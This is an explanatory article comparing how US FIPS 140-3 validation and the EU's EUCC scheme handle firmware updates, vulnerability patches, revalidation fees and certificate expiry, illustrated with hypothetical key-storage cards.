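# Keeping hardware security certifications valid through firmware updates and newly found flaws

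## What a hardware security certificate covers and how it lapses

A hardware security certificate is a public statement by an authority that a named version of a device met a stated security standard when a laboratory tested it. Banks, card issuers and governments rely on certificates when they buy smart cards, payment terminals, key-storage devices and security chips, because few buyers can test the products themselves. For US federal agencies, a certificate is nearly a requirement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats data encrypted with uncertified cryptography as unprotected plaintext.

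The laboratory tests a device only once. Afterwards the vendor keeps changing the firmware, the stored software that runs the device's hardware, and researchers keep finding flaws. Within months, a buyer's device may be rather different from the one the laboratory examined.

### From test to certificate

A vendor makes the product and applies for the certificate. A testing laboratory, usually a private firm that an accreditation body has checked for competence, runs the tests and writes a report. An authority reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate. The vendor pays the laboratory, so the authority's review is also a check on the laboratory.

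In North America, the authority is the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US and Canadian governments announced in 1995 and still run together, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). It certifies, or in its own term "validates", cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, firmware or software inside a defined boundary that does the encryption and holds the keys. The laboratory submits its results and pays a fee, and the file then waits until a reviewer is available, as NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains. The reviewer sends comments to the laboratory. Once they have resolved the comments, the CMVP issues the certificate and adds the module to a public database.

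The European Union's scheme, EUCC, is based on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) and has applied since February 2025. It covers IT products of all kinds and divides the authority's job among several bodies. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the results. A national cybersecurity authority supervises everyone involved and checks a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year. Vendors may not assess their own products at any level.

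The CMVP tests against FIPS 140-3, a US standard that took effect in September 2019 and replaces FIPS 140-2. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, it takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and its test methods from ISO/IEC 24759, and NIST modifies both through its own supplements. There are four security levels in each of 11 areas, including firmware security, physical security and self-tests. For physical security, Level 1 requires little more than sound commercial parts, Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show tampering, and Level 3 requires circuits that erase the keys when someone opens the case. At Level 4, the module must detect an intrusion from any direction and withstand abnormal voltage and temperature.

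EUCC uses the Common Criteria, an international standard that has no single list of requirements for every product. The vendor writes a security target, a document of claims about the product, often by following a ready-made profile for that type of product, and the laboratory tests those claims. Seven Evaluation Assurance Levels grade how closely evaluators study the design and its development. A separate scale from 1 to 5, AVA_VAN, grades the search for vulnerabilities and matters more here. Evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and the total is its "attack potential". The product must withstand attackers of basic potential at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, enhanced-basic at AVA_VAN.3, moderate at AVA_VAN.4 and high at AVA_VAN.5. The European Commission groups AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 as assurance level "substantial" and the other three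 as "high".

### What the certificate names and what it leaves out

The KV-7 is a hypothetical card in a bank's server that stores the keys the bank uses to sign payments. A laboratory tests hardware revision B with firmware 3.2. In March 2026 the vendor obtains a CMVP certificate at Level 3 and an EUCC certificate at AVA_VAN.5.

According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, the public CMVP entry gives the module's version, part number or release and, where relevant, the environment in which the laboratory ran it. The entry may also carry caveats, which NIST's *Caveats* describes as conditions or limitations that help a user judge the risk. The EUCC certificate lists the version, the laboratory, the edition of the standard, the AVA_VAN level, the date of issue and the period of validity. An accompanying report gives each component's version number and the settings the laboratory used. A vendor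 who sells under an EUCC certificate must commit to selling products "strictly identical" to the certified one.

The Common Criteria certificate covers an exact part and version, called the target of evaluation, which can be smaller than the whole product. If the vendor left the KV-7's remote-management port out of the target, the certificate gives the bank no assurance about that port.

Certification also has less visible gaps. According to the NIST page, nobody at the CMVP verifies the vendor's description of a module, and the standard has no requirements on the supply chain or on who owns the supplier. If another company builds the KV-7 into a payment server, NIST lets it claim that the server contains a validated module, but the server itself is not validated and nobody has checked that it uses the card correctly. When a vendor calls a product "compliant", that is the vendor's own claim.

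Certification testing can miss flaws. The CMVP does conformance testing, in which a laboratory checks the module against each requirement, so a module can pass and still contain a flaw that no requirement covers. Common Criteria evaluators do look for exploitable flaws, but only up to the chosen attack potential and with the attack methods known at the time.

### Updates, attestation and borrowed parts

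Vendors who can replace firmware after sale usually sign their updates to stop others from replacing it too. The vendor computes a hash of the new file, a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a private key. The device stores the matching public key, or a hash of that key, where an attacker cannot alter it, and installs only files with valid signatures. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a running log of changes to the CMVP's guidance, gives the hash of a public key as an example of such a "trusted anchor". A valid signature proves who released the file, but the file may still have flaws.

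But last year's release still carries a genuine signature, despite its flaws, so an attacker may try to reinstall it. Many devices therefore have rollback protection. A counter, often made of fuses that cannot be reset once burned, records the oldest acceptable version, and the device will not load anything older. This improves security but complicates certification, because once the bank has moved its KV-7 cards beyond the certified release, it may be unable to go back.

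Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check which firmware a device is running. The device computes a digest of its firmware as it starts. When a checker sends it a random number, the device signs the number and the digest together with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. The random number keeps anyone from replaying an old report. The checker then compares the digest with a list of known releases. The bank needs both the certificate and attestation to tell whether its server runs the release the laboratory tested. The method depends on the signing key staying secret, since a thief who extracts it can forge reports. Governance features for AI chips, which would let others check or limit a chip's location, use or licence, would rely on the same method.

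Most devices contain parts from more than one company. The KV-7, for example, might contain a security chip from another manufacturer with its own certificate. EUCC calls such a device a composite product, and the laboratory evaluates the new product together with the certified part its security depends on. This reduces repeated testing, but a problem with the chip also affects every product built on it.

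How a flaw can be fixed depends on where it is. If it is in replaceable firmware, the vendor can send a correction to every card in use. If it is in the circuits, or in start-up code permanently written at the factory, no update can remove it. New firmware can sometimes work around such a flaw, for instance by switching off the faulty circuit and doing its work more slowly in software. Otherwise the owner has to replace the hardware or accept the risk. In some cases, the distinction between the two kinds of flaw depends on definitions. In April 2026, NIST rewrote its guidance on "non-reconfigurable memory" to base the definition on whether a memory technology allows one round of programming or many.

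### Four ways to lose the match

The simplest case is a change to the product. In September 2026 the vendor of the KV-7 releases firmware 3.3, which signs payments faster. Under NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026), the new version is not validated because the changed code is untested, though the old version keeps its validation. The vendor must seek revalidation, the CMVP's review of a changed module that already has a certificate. In the EU, the outcome depends on whether the certification body classes the change as minor or major. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme, a change to the product's environment also counts, including the place where the vendor develops it. Moving the KV-7's build servers to another site could therefore count as a change.

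A newly found flaw can undermine a certificate even if the card has not changed. Suppose that in January 2027 a researcher shows that firmware 3.2 leaks parts of the signing key through tiny differences in how long each signature takes. The details on the certificate are still accurate, but it no longer gives the bank the assurance it wanted. If the vendor closes the leak in firmware 3.4, the bank must choose between a certified card with a publicly known flaw and a repaired card without a certificate. NIST strongly recommends patching, followed by a quick revalidation, but leaves the decision to each agency because, it says, the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to make it. That advice is hard to reconcile with the rule that uncertified cryptography counts as plaintext. It also doesn't help with a flaw in the silicon, which a firmware update may not be able to fix. A milder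 form of the problem arises without any specific flaw, because attack methods improve. A card that met AVA_VAN.5 in 2026 might fail the same test three years later. EUCC calls a renewed check of an unchanged product a reassessment.

Rule changes can also affect a certificate. If NIST withdrew approval in 2028 from the algorithm the KV-7 uses to exchange keys, the CMVP might move the card's certificate to the historical list, even though the card had not changed and nobody had broken it. NIST tells agencies not to put historical modules into new systems, though they may buy them for old ones and may keep using them after weighing the risk themselves. Revocation is more serious, because the vendor can no longer cite the certificate to show compliance. There are precedents for such rule changes. NIST moved away from Triple-DES, an old cipher, in January 2024, and a September 2020 schedule on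 its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page said that all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would become historical on 21 September 2026. Smaller revisions are frequent. The log of NIST guidance shows four between February and November 2026, one of which requires physical sources of randomness to be evaluated under several operating conditions from 2027. In the EU, new evaluation documents generally apply only to certification work that starts after they take effect, including reassessments and re-evaluations. The KV-7 therefore keeps its certificate for now, and the vendor has to meet the new tests when it next submits the card.

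Certificates also expire. A full CMVP certificate stays on the active list for five years, a limit NIST introduced in February 2017, and an EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer term. If nothing else happens, the KV-7's certificates expire in March 2031 at the latest. When one module uses functions of another, the CMVP moves the dependent module to the historical list on the day the other's term ends, even if its own term runs longer. If the KV-7 uses a second validated module whose term ends in 2029, it moves to the historical list that year. Interim validations also have a shorter term.

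### Three views of what to certify

These cases overlap, most of all when the repair to a flawed product is itself a change that ends its certificate, and people disagree about what an authority should do. One view is that it should certify only the tested version, because nobody has examined any other. The CMVP starts from this view, so an owner who patches promptly runs uncertified firmware until the new version is revalidated. EUCC leans towards letting the certificate follow the product through reviewed changes, with a light procedure for small ones and new testing for large ones, which relies heavily on whoever decides which changes are small. Others would certify either the vendor's process for making and delivering updates or each release as it comes out. Certifying the process could remove most of the wait, but it means trusting firmware that no outsider has tested before it ships.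 Certifying each release keeps the outside test but needs laboratories that can work as fast as vendors publish.

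## The view that only the tested version counts: the US rules

The CMVP starts from the strictest of these views, and the case for it is stronger than vendors waiting for a review may think. A certificate records what a laboratory observed when it ran one firmware file on one piece of hardware. Those observations are evidence about a second file only if it behaves like the first in every way that matters for security, and nobody knows whether it does until someone checks. NIST gives much the same reason in its advice on patching.

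Small changes to firmware often have large effects. Firmware 3.3 of the KV-7, the hypothetical payment card, signs faster than 3.2. Suppose the programmer gained the speed by skipping a multiplication whenever a bit of the key is zero. The change is a few lines long and every signature is still correct, so the firmware passes ordinary tests. But a thief who can time the card precisely can now start to reconstruct the key.

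Hardware changes can also require retesting. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* sets out how much retesting a difference between two models requires. If a vendor replaces a 500 GB hard disk with a 1 TB one, a parts list is enough. If the vendor replaces a 256 GB hard disk with a 256 GB solid-state drive, the laboratory has to run the complete set of regression tests (repeats of earlier tests to check that nothing has broken), because the two kinds of drive keep firmware and secret keys in different places. The amount of memory can also affect how much retesting is needed if the device gathers its randomness there.

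Tying the certificate to a version number means that the vendor doesn't decide which changes are harmless. The vendor's engineers know the product best, but their employer saves money if they call a change harmless. The version number also gives buyers something to check. According to NIST, before the CMVP existed, each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without common requirements. Now an official can compare the version on the device with the version on a public list.

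This argument is about evidence, though, and it doesn't show that the tested version is safer to run. When an owner has to choose between certified firmware with a published flaw and an uncertified patch, the flaw is usually a much stronger reason to distrust the old version than the missing test report is to doubt the patch.

### Patch first, validate afterwards

NIST more or less accepts this. The old version keeps its validation and the patched one has none, but NIST says a quick fix followed by an expedited validation is generally the best course for government agencies.

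An agency that follows the advice runs uncertified cryptography for a while, with only its own risk assessment to show an auditor. (FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for US agencies, has a policy of its own for providers in this position.)

The patch has to come from the vendor. Under NIST's management manual, any modification by a user voids a module's validation, even if the user is an agency with the skill to repair the module itself. A user may recompile unmodified source code, but only by the method given in the module's security policy, the public document that describes how to operate the module as certified.

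How much the uncertified interval matters depends on how long it lasts, but there is little public information about that. The CMVP's list of modules in process can show long waits. For example, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from a site that keeps daily copies of the list, shows an Intel module waiting 250 days for a reviewer from June 2025. But according to NIST, the list includes only submissions that lead to a new certificate. Security patches normally update an existing certificate, so they don't appear there. The CMVP puts them in separate queues, which it expects to move faster, but outsiders can't use the list to check this.

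### The routes back to a certificate

A vendor doesn't have to start again after every change. The rules below come from version 2.4 of the manual, which NIST dated May 2025 and has since archived. It describes twelve "submission scenarios", and NIST used the same scenario names in its January 2026 fee schedule. Six of the twelve matter for firmware updates and flaws. The others cover changes such as new contact details, rebranding, or a move to another platform.

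| Scenario | What may change | What the laboratory tests | Guidance that applies | Certificate and term | NIST fee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-security-relevant (NSRL) | Hardware, software or firmware, if no security-relevant item is affected | The requirements affected, including at least the version number, on one configuration | As at the original validation | Same certificate, same end date | $2,500 |
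| CVE | Security-relevant code, only as far as needed to fix a published flaw | The requirements affected, plus a subset of the standard regression tests | As at the original validation, plus standing guidance on CVEs | Same certificate, same end date; the flawed version normally comes off | $2,500 |
| Algorithm transition (TRNS) | Only what is needed to deal with an algorithm that is losing approval | The requirements affected, plus a subset of the standard regression tests | As at the original validation, plus current rules for that algorithm | New certificate, old end date | $2,500 |
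| Physical enclosure (PHYS) | The enclosure only | All physical security features of the new enclosure | As at the original validation | Same certificate, same end date | $2,500 |
| Update (UPDT) | Less than 30% of the security items in each of five categories | The requirements affected, plus the full set of regression tests | All current guidance | New certificate, new five-year term | $5,500 |
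| Full submission (FS) | Anything | Everything | All current guidance | New certificate, new five-year term | $16,000 at Level 1 to $19,000 at Level 4 |

All of these must go through a testing laboratory, which has to examine each modification, confirm that it fits the chosen scenario, and establish that nothing else has changed, even by accident. A vendor who switches laboratories has to give the new one the source code and design documents for both the old and new versions, and the new laboratory must first confirm that the old version is the one the CMVP certified.

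Vendors pay the laboratory on top of these government fees. NIST also charges an extended fee of $1,000 to $4,000 when a review takes unusual effort. Its 2020 schedule had no basic charge for a CVE revalidation under FIPS 140-3. By January 2024 the charge was $2,000, and since January 2025 it has been $2,500, while the equivalent fix to an older FIPS 140-2 module remained free. The charge is small for a company that sells security hardware, but it is odd to start charging for the submission NIST most wants vendors to make.

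The scenarios with "as at the original validation" in the fourth column are more generous than they look, because NIST revises its guidance several times a year. The November 2026 revision added three items, two on random-number generation and one on environmental testing, although many entries in the log are small clarifications. A vendor who fixes a CVE can ignore nearly all of these changes, but one who files an update has to bring the whole module, including the unchanged parts, up to the guidance in force on the day of submission.

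In April 2022 the CMVP began to certify entropy sources, the components that supply a module's random numbers, separately from modules. Under NIST's rules, an older module with the previous kind of entropy claim on its certificate can keep that claim through a CVE fix but not through an update. A vendor that updates the module therefore needs a separate entropy validation. If that is a full submission, NIST charges another $5,500, which doubles its fee for an update that may have nothing to do with random numbers.

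These rules allow small exceptions to the strict view. In NIST's example of a harmless change, two hardware models share one firmware component. If the new component compiles to an identical file for both, the laboratory may test it on only one of them, so the certificate can list a combination that no laboratory has run. At physical security Level 1, a vendor may also move unmodified firmware to another platform and affirm that it still complies. The vendor then bears all the responsibility, and the CMVP makes no statement about whether the module works correctly on the new platform. The KV-7 is not eligible for this exception because it is at Level 3.

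### The 30% rule

A changed module can be submitted as an update, rather than as a full submission, only if no more than 30% of the security items in any of five categories have changed. NIST's categories are algorithms and other security functions, sensitive parameters (such as keys and passwords), approved services, self-tests, and the security states in the module's finite state model, which maps the conditions the module can be in. The laboratory calculates the percentage for each category separately. For example, if a module has 10 approved services and the vendor changes 2 of them, the change to services is 20%. Vendors are likely to care about the limit because the fee is $5,500 for an update and at least $16,000 for a full submission.

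Because the ratios are never added together, a module with a quarter of its items changed in all five categories still qualifies, while one that changes only 2 of its 6 self-tests (33%) does not. Simple devices are more likely to need a full submission, since one change is a larger share of a short list. It is unclear whether a change of exactly 30% qualifies, because NIST writes "less than" 30% in one sentence and rules out only changes that "exceed" 30% in another.

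A larger weakness is that the rule counts items regardless of what they do. A mistake in the key-generation routine could ruin the whole module, yet it might count as only 1 algorithm out of 12. The laboratory's regression tests are the real safeguard against such a mistake, while the percentage mostly decides the price and whether the rest of the module gets a full retest. The CMVP can also review the submission, decide that the changes exceed 30%, and require a full submission.

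The rule also does not obviously limit how much a vendor can change over time. NIST measures each change against the previously validated version, so four successive updates of 25% could in principle replace every service in a module without a full submission. Each update would have to pass the full regression tests and meet current guidance, so this is less of a loophole than it seems, but the final module might have little in common with the one the laboratory tested in full.

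If a vendor wants a higher security level in any area, the CMVP treats the device as a new module and requires a full submission. A vendor can lower a level through an update, but the affected area must be fully tested. A vendor can also file an update for an unchanged module to get a new five-year term, as long as the module meets current guidance.

### Three changes to one firmware

Suppose the vendor of the KV-7 also sells a cheaper card, the KV-2. The KV-2 has firmware 1.0, ten approved services and a Level 3 certificate that runs from January 2027 to January 2032. The NIST fee for the full submission was $17,500.

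In April 2027 the vendor releases firmware 1.1, which corrects a misspelt log message, a non-security-relevant change. The vendor sends the laboratory the differences in the source code. The laboratory goes through all the requirements to find any that the change affects, and checks at least that the card reports its new version number correctly. It does not need to retest the algorithms. The CMVP adds 1.1 to the existing certificate, next to 1.0, and the end date stays at January 2032. Until the CMVP adds 1.1, a card running it is uncertified. Vendors therefore have a reason to hold small fixes and release several together.

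In September 2027 a researcher shows that the card fails to check the length of imported key files, so a malformed file makes it leak part of its memory. The flaw receives a CVE number and the vendor writes firmware 1.2. The CVE route allows 1.2 to differ from the certified version only by the repair and whatever the repair directly requires, such as the new version number. If the engineers have already added unfinished features to their working copy of the code, they have to repair the certified version separately. If the CMVP were still reviewing 1.1, the vendor would have to wait for that review to finish or return to 1.0, because a vendor cannot file a revalidation on top of a submission still in the queue.

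The laboratory tests the requirements that the repair affects and runs the shorter set of regression tests. When the CMVP finishes, say in December, it adds firmware 1.2 to the certificate and removes the flawed firmware. NIST calls the previous version "in essence, Revoked". Both 1.0 and 1.1 contain the flaw, so presumably it removes both.

Suppose two agencies own the card. One installs the patch in September, as NIST advises, and its cards are unvalidated until December. The other waits for the certificate, so its cards stay validated until December and lose that status on the day the CMVP updates the entry. Those cards haven't changed, and they had the flaw all along. This explains an apparent contradiction in NIST's documents. The old version keeps its validation when the vendor releases a patch, but normally loses it when the CMVP validates the patch.

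The rule makes sense, because otherwise the public list would still show firmware with a known flaw as validated. But it is hard on owners who can't easily take a device out of service, and the manual's section on this route mentions no grace period for them. It also gives vendors some incentive to delay filing for the patched version, because filing ends validated status for every customer who hasn't updated yet. If the vendor doesn't file, the old version stays on the list unless the CMVP acts on the flaw.

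The old version can stay validated in two ways. The CMVP may make an exception if the vendor shows that instructions in the security policy can contain the flaw while the module still meets the standard, for instance by telling operators to import keys only through a channel the flaw doesn't affect. Or, if the vendor can address the CVE without any security-relevant change, it can use the non-security-relevant route, which has no rule removing the earlier version. The old version's status can therefore depend on how the laboratory classifies a small code change.

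In 2028 the vendor develops firmware 2.0, which adds a service that exports an encrypted backup of the keys. This adds one service to the existing ten (10%), one algorithm to eight (12.5%), two keys to sixteen (12.5%), one self-test to eight (12.5%), and no states. Every ratio is below 30%, so this is an update. The laboratory runs the full set of regression tests and checks the card against the 2028 guidance. The submission joins the same first-come, first-served queue as entirely new modules.

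Firmware 2.0 cannot share a certificate with 1.2, because versions on one certificate must have identical services, algorithms and self-tests, among other things. Version 2.0 gets a new five-year certificate. The old certificate should stay valid until January 2032, so customers who don't want the backup service can keep using 1.2. If somebody later finds a flaw in code that both versions use, the vendor will probably have to update two certificates.

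The three changes cost the vendor $10,500 in NIST fees, compared with $52,500 for three full submissions at Level 3. The vendor could have saved some of that by holding the CVE patch for 2.0, since NIST lets an update be combined with any other scenario, but the security fix would have waited in the slower queue.

The rules are looser for a module still awaiting its first certificate. While the module waits for a reviewer, the laboratory can send in a corrected submission, including one with a CVE fix, and keep its place in the queue. The CMVP also accepts such fixes later, while the laboratory is answering the reviewers' comments. It does not accept placeholders, which are submissions of firmware that the vendor never meant to certify, made only to get a place in the queue.

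### When somebody reports a flaw

A vendor that files a CVE revalidation has already decided to fix a flaw, but the CMVP also has to deal with flaws it learns about in other ways, such as from a researcher or an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. NIST describes a process in which the US and Canadian authorities and the testing laboratory investigate how the flaw affects the validation. The two authorities then revoke the certificate, add a caveat to the public entry, or take no action.

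The laboratory may have missed the flaw, and it now helps judge how serious the flaw is. The authorities may tell the accreditation body that the laboratory's work fell short. They also issue penalty points, and a laboratory can receive five when a security flaw or non-compliance is found in a module. If it reaches 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends that the accreditation body suspend it. These sanctions should make laboratories more careful before they submit a report, but may also make them less willing to judge a flaw in a module they passed as serious, though the authorities make the final decision.

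Vendors and laboratories that discover a problem themselves must notify the CMVP and propose a date for the correction. The CMVP considers how severe the problem is, how soon it will be corrected and whether the vendor reported it unprompted, which the CMVP encourages. It may leave the certificate active until the revalidation is finished. If the correction is late, it may move the certificate to the historical or the revoked list. A module on the active list may therefore have a problem that the CMVP already knows about.

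### Historical and revoked

Revocation is for certificates that should no longer count at all. NIST's examples are a flaw that typically needs a code change to correct, the discovery that the vendor used false information, and documentation errors that affect an operator's security, such as a wrong version number.

A certificate becomes historical for milder reasons, such as an expired term or an algorithm that has lost approval. The vendor can still repair the module through the CVE, update and algorithm-transition scenarios, but not through the routes for harmless changes and new enclosures. A CVE repair does not change the end date, so an expired module stays historical after the fix. Only an update or a full submission gives it a new term. A vendor who wants to correct a log message in an expired module must therefore bring the whole module up to current guidance or leave the message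 as it is.

When an algorithm is about to lose approval, a vendor that submits a compliant revalidation before the deadline can normally keep its certificate active until the CMVP finishes, even if that takes months longer. The CMVP can refuse this if it considers the security problem unacceptable. A vendor that misses the deadline can still get a new active certificate, provided that the old one's term hasn't expired and nothing else had made it historical.

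NIST's view is that, under FIPS 140-3, a vendor can rarely handle an algorithm's loss of approval just by reclassifying it as unapproved in the documents and leaving the firmware alone. The module itself must signal when it is running an approved service, and firmware written before the change would keep giving that signal for a service that is no longer approved. Withdrawing an algorithm's approval therefore usually forces a firmware release, which must then go through revalidation like any other.

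When a validated module moves to the historical list, any module that embeds it moves too, whether the cause is an expired term or an algorithm that is no longer approved. Suppose a company's certified backup appliance embeds an encryption library from the KV-2's vendor. If the library becomes historical in 2029, so does the appliance. The appliance maker cannot repair the library, so it has to wait for the vendor to get a new certificate or switch to another library. If it submits its own revalidation early, the CMVP may put it on hold until the library is finished, and the laboratory must then account for any changes made to the library in the meantime. The appliance maker can therefore end up waiting for the library's validation and then for its own.

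## The view that a certificate can follow the product through changes: the EU rules

The CMVP's rules are based on the idea that a test of one firmware file is evidence about that file only. Supporters of graded review reply that a reviewer can compare two files. Suppose firmware 3.5 of the KV-7, the hypothetical payment card, differs from 3.4 only in the wording of a log message. The laboratory's results on tamper detection, key storage and signing still apply to 3.5, and repeating the tests would produce no new information. Supporters conclude that the effort of a review should depend on what the change could affect, so most updates need no new evaluation.

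Vendors also react to the cost of retesting. According to ISO's draft *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), developers often supply updated versions of certified products, but "the effort to re-certify these versions has mostly been avoided". If so, requiring a full test of every version leaves many owners with firmware that no outsider has checked. A lighter check that vendors actually use would be better. This is probably the best argument for graded review, because it is based on the firmware owners run.

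This view holds only if most updates don't affect security and someone can identify the ones that do. The CMVP accepts part of the argument, since it has its own simpler process for changes that don't affect security. But in the US a laboratory must examine even a corrected spelling mistake, whereas under EUCC such a change may not need a laboratory.

### An older practice made into law

Certification bodies call this practice assurance continuity. It dates from at least 2004, under the international arrangement by which countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from Sweden's national certification body, CSEC, describes it as a way to extend a certificate to an updated version of a product without a completely new certification.

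The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2017), a guide for smart cards and similar devices, has more detail. For a minor change, the vendor writes an analysis of the change and runs its own regression tests, and the certificate then applies to the new version as well. This is called maintenance. For a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product and reuses whatever earlier results still apply. The guide offers no fixed method for telling minor from major, because nobody can predict every possible change to every product. It gives worked examples instead:

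- If a chip maker reduces the memory on offer by blocking part of it, the change is minor.
- If the maker moves production to another factory, the change is typically major, even with the same design, and the laboratory should check whether the new chips leak more information.
- A change to the interface of the random-number generator can be minor, but a change to its entropy source is major.
- Moving a cryptographic library to a different kind of memory is major, even if the vendor doesn't alter a line of it.
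- A new RSA key length is major, because it might weaken the masking that hides the key from an eavesdropper.
- A change to the bootloader, the code that loads other firmware, is minor if the vendor uses the bootloader only in a secure site and blocks it permanently before delivery. Otherwise it can be major.

The size of a change is therefore a poor indicator of its grade. In the guide's examples, the grade depends on what the changed part does and what an attacker could reach through it, factors that the CMVP's 30% rule largely leaves out.

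EUCC inherited the practice, and in December 2025 the European Commission gave the two grades legal definitions. A change to the product or its surroundings is minor if it "does not adversely impact the assurance" that the certificate states, and major if it "may adversely impact" that assurance. The certification body can therefore call a change minor only if it concludes that the change does not reduce that assurance, so doubtful cases should go to the laboratory.

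This definition looks stricter than the older guide's, which called a change minor if its impact was too small to require repeating the evaluators' work. Read literally, the new definition excludes any change that reduces assurance, even slightly. But the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe minor changes as having a "limited effect", so certification bodies may continue much as before.

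### From the vendor's request to the decision

The procedure is in Annex IV of the regulation. The vendor, as holder of the certificate, can ask the certification body for a review when the certificate has less than nine months left, when the product or something else that could affect its security has changed, or when the vendor wants the laboratory to repeat the search for vulnerabilities against current attacks. (The last of these can lead to a reassessment.)

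Under the European Commission's rules, the vendor of a changed product must send an impact analysis report. The report identifies the product, describes the changes, and lists the documents and test records behind the original certificate that the changes affect. It then explains how the vendor has revised that evidence and gives a conclusion on how each change affects assurance.

The certification body examines the report and decides whether the change is minor or major. If the vendor has altered its development environment, for instance by moving the KV-7's build servers, the body may first ask the laboratory to evaluate only the affected safeguards. The laboratory writes a partial report, which the body uses to classify the change. Annex IV contains no deadline for the decision.

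If the change is minor, the certification body confirms the existing certificate and writes a maintenance report, which ENISA publishes. The body issues no new certificate, so the old expiry date presumably stands. If the change is major, the laboratory re-evaluates the product and writes a new technical report, which the certification body reviews.

After a review, the body can confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has either the same scope and a later expiry date or a different scope. It can also suspend the certificate while the vendor fixes a problem. A replacement's identifier keeps the year of the first certificate so that buyers can trace the product's history.

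The December 2025 amendment also lets a certification body certify a product series, a group of products from one vendor that share a functional basis but may differ in hardware or firmware. This could spare the KV-7's vendor some separate applications for close variants of the card, though the body decides case by case whether to certify a series.

### Why the urgent patch is a major change

According to the European Commission's recitals, minor changes include editorial corrections, changes to the environment of the target of evaluation that leave the target itself unchanged, and changes to the target that don't affect the evidence behind the certificate. Major changes include most changes to the set of assurance requirements the vendor claims, weaker or different controls on the development site that could affect how securely the vendor builds the product, and changes made "to resolve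 an exploitable vulnerability".

The most important patches go through the most demanding process. For example, the KV-7's firmware 3.4 closes a leak of the signing key, and every bank that owns the card needs it quickly. Yet it requires re-evaluation, while a corrected log message requires only maintenance.

This has a reasonable defence. The Commission explains that a bug fix can have unpredictable effects even when it changes only one part of the product. The flaw is also evidence that the laboratory's earlier conclusion about that code was wrong, so nobody should reuse that part of the old evaluation. Re-evaluation need not be long. For a change to security-relevant code, the Joint Interpretation Library guide suggests a minimum set of penetration tests, and for some cryptographic changes it accepts simple verification.

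The EU route is still harder than the American one in that an EUCC re-evaluation uses the current evaluation documents, whereas the CMVP's CVE route normally exempts the vendor from newer guidance. In December 2025, the Commission adopted new versions of the documents that evaluators use to score attacks on smart cards and on hardware devices with security boxes. A vendor with an older certificate who needs to fix one bug might therefore have to show that the repaired product also withstands newer attacks. This is good for the owner's security in the long run, but it adds work while the vendor is trying to release a fix.

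The word "exploitable" also matters, because in the Common Criteria it depends on how capable an attacker the certificate assumes. If a product is certified at AVA_VAN.2 and only an attacker with high attack potential could use the flaw, the fix might count as minor. Some certification bodies may be stricter. Combitech (2026), a Swedish company with both a certification body and a testing laboratory, gives any security-related bug fix as an example of a possible major change.

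The Commission's recitals allow a certification body to treat a collection of minor changes as major if together they have a significant impact on security. This puts some limit on gradual drift, which the CMVP's 30% rule does not obviously do. The recitals give no threshold, but Combitech treats a series of up to 30 minor changes as minor and a longer series as major.

Combitech's count is easy to apply but fits the law badly. It covers series of changes that "may collectively alter the threat surface or level of assurance", but under the legal definition a change that may reduce assurance is already major, however many steps it took. Combitech presents the rule as its interpretation of ENISA's guidelines, so another certification body may apply a different rule. ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) give examples to reduce such differences, but they are recommendations and,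 unlike the evaluation documents annexed to the regulation, do not bind certification bodies.

### The vendor grades its own changes

Critics of graded review object that the vendor writes the analysis, proposes the grade and saves money if the change is graded "minor". A vendor could hide a risk, but it could also fail to notice one. The programmer who made the KV-7's signing routine faster by skipping multiplications would honestly describe the change as a speed improvement with no effect on security. A certification body that read only that description would not learn about the risk.

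One safeguard is to grade changes by type, which gives the vendor's opinion less weight. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's examples, any change to a cryptographic implementation is major, so the faster signing routine would go to a laboratory regardless of its programmer's opinion. Under the guide, the vendor should also hand over the differences in source code and compiled output so a reviewer can confirm which parts changed. These measures work well for code with an obvious security role, but less well when a change to an ordinary function affects a sensitive one, because somebody has to read the code and suspect the side effect.

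The European Commission has other checks. The certification body, not the vendor, makes the decision. The vendor must commit to supplying complete and correct information, and can lose the certificate for failing to do so. National authorities also sample at least 4% of certificates each year. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of selection during a five-year term, but they choose by risk, so the chance is higher for some products and lower for others. They sample certificates, not individual changes. At least every five years, experts from other countries assess each certification body that issues certificates at level "high". These checks seem more likely to catch a careless certification body than a single misjudged update.

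Publishing the maintenance reports could also help, since researchers and competitors can read them, but the reports may not include the vendor's reasoning. Before December 2025, the regulation required an introduction, a description of the changes and the affected evidence, without the vendor's conclusions about their impact. The amended regulation no longer specifies what the reports must contain.

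Combitech answers the objection more directly by having its laboratory write the impact analysis, using information from the vendor. An outsider then sees every change before anyone grades it. However, even a small change takes laboratory time, and the vendor and Combitech must sign a statement of work before the process continues, which removes some of the advantage over the US system. The laboratory and the certification body also belong to the same company, although Combitech requires them to remain strictly independent. Combitech is accredited only up to AVA_VAN.3, so the vendor of the KV-7, which has an AVA_VAN.5 certificate, would have to go elsewhere.

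### Patches under a procedure approved in advance

EUCC has a separate route for vendors who want to release some patches before anyone reviews them. To use it, the vendor must submit a patch management procedure during certification. The procedure covers how the vendor develops and releases patches, the mechanism in the product that installs them, and evaluation activities to show that the mechanism works.

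The laboratory then checks that the vendor has built the mechanism as described and that it performs as claimed. It also checks that the boundary of the target of evaluation is clear enough that changes outside it do not affect the security inside. For the KV-7, these checks would presumably include signature verification of new firmware.

What happens to a later patch depends on what it changes.

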